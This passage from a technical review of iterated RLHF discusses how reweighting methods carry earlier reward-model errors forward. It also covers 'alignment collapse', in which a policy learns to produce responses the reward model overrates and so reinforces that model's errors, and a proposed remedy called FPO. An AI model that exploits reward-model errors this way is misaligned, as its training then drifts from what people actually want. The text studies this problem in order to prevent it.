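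This result matters for reweighting because RAFT, SPPO and iterated DPO all start each round from the previous policy. With exact updates, the resulting policy depends on the sum of the scores from all rounds, so the first reward model's errors remain and later models have to outweigh them. If training instead restarts from the initial policy each round, the result depends only on the newest reward model, which has learned from all the data. However, the policy then moves less because changes don't accumulate over rounds, which Wolf and colleagues also describe as a limitation.

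Methods that pull the policy towards a fixed reference, such as DAR and WIND, fall in between. Each round of DAR multiplies the influence of earlier scores by 1 − α, so at α = 0.1 a score keeps about 35 per cent of its influence after ten more rounds.

In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the moving reference helped PPO mostly in programming, where test cases gave reliable rewards. In dialogue, where a learned model supplied the rewards, it raised the score only from 0.716 to 0.718. This result contradicts the advice to restart less than it seems to, because moving away from the original model helps more when the reward is reliable.

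The study used very small models and a KL penalty of only 0.0001, which encourages over-optimisation, so its exact thresholds do not apply to larger systems. Its comparison of ways to train the reward model should matter for any method that updates its scorer. Many of the reweighting experiments described earlier never updated theirs. SPPO, for example, used the same PairRM judge for all three rounds, so it generated new responses each round but never corrected the judge's mistakes.

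Retraining the reward model is not a complete safeguard either, because the policy influences the data that the reward model learns from. The policy learns to produce more of the responses that the reward model overrates. These responses then make up much of the next training set, and retraining can reinforce the reward model's errors. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) analyse this feedback loop in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* and call the result alignment collapse.

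Their analysis compares an ordinary policy, which treats the current reward model as fixed, with one that takes into account how its responses will change the model's future scores. The second kind of policy maximises an adjusted reward. If the reward model trains by squared error against the true value U, the adjusted reward is

r̃(x,y) = r(x,y) − c(x,y) · ( r(x,y) − U(x,y) )

The factor c measures how strongly learning from this response would affect the policy's average score. When c is positive, the adjustment lowers the reward of overrated responses and raises that of underrated ones. For example, if the reward model overrates a response by 2 points and c is 0.5, the response's reward falls by 1 point.

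PPO omits this adjustment, and so does an exact reweighting update, because the reweighting factor exp(r/β) uses the current reward unadjusted. The adjustment is the same whether the KL penalty is measured against the original model or the previous round's policy. Replacing gradient steps with reweighting therefore does not remove the cause of the collapse.

Gauthier and colleagues propose foresighted policy optimization (FPO), which adds an approximate version of the missing term as a penalty. They report that it prevented collapse in small simulations and in training with Llama-3.2-1B. Their proofs assume that the reward model's loss has a single minimum and curves upward everywhere around it, which is not true of large neural networks.

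Their theory also has the reward model learn only from the current policy's responses, but Wolf and colleagues got the best results by keeping earlier comparisons too. With the old data, the reward model keeps training on text that the policy no longer writes. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiments with small networks, collapse was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true preferences. More data of the same kind cannot fix this problem.
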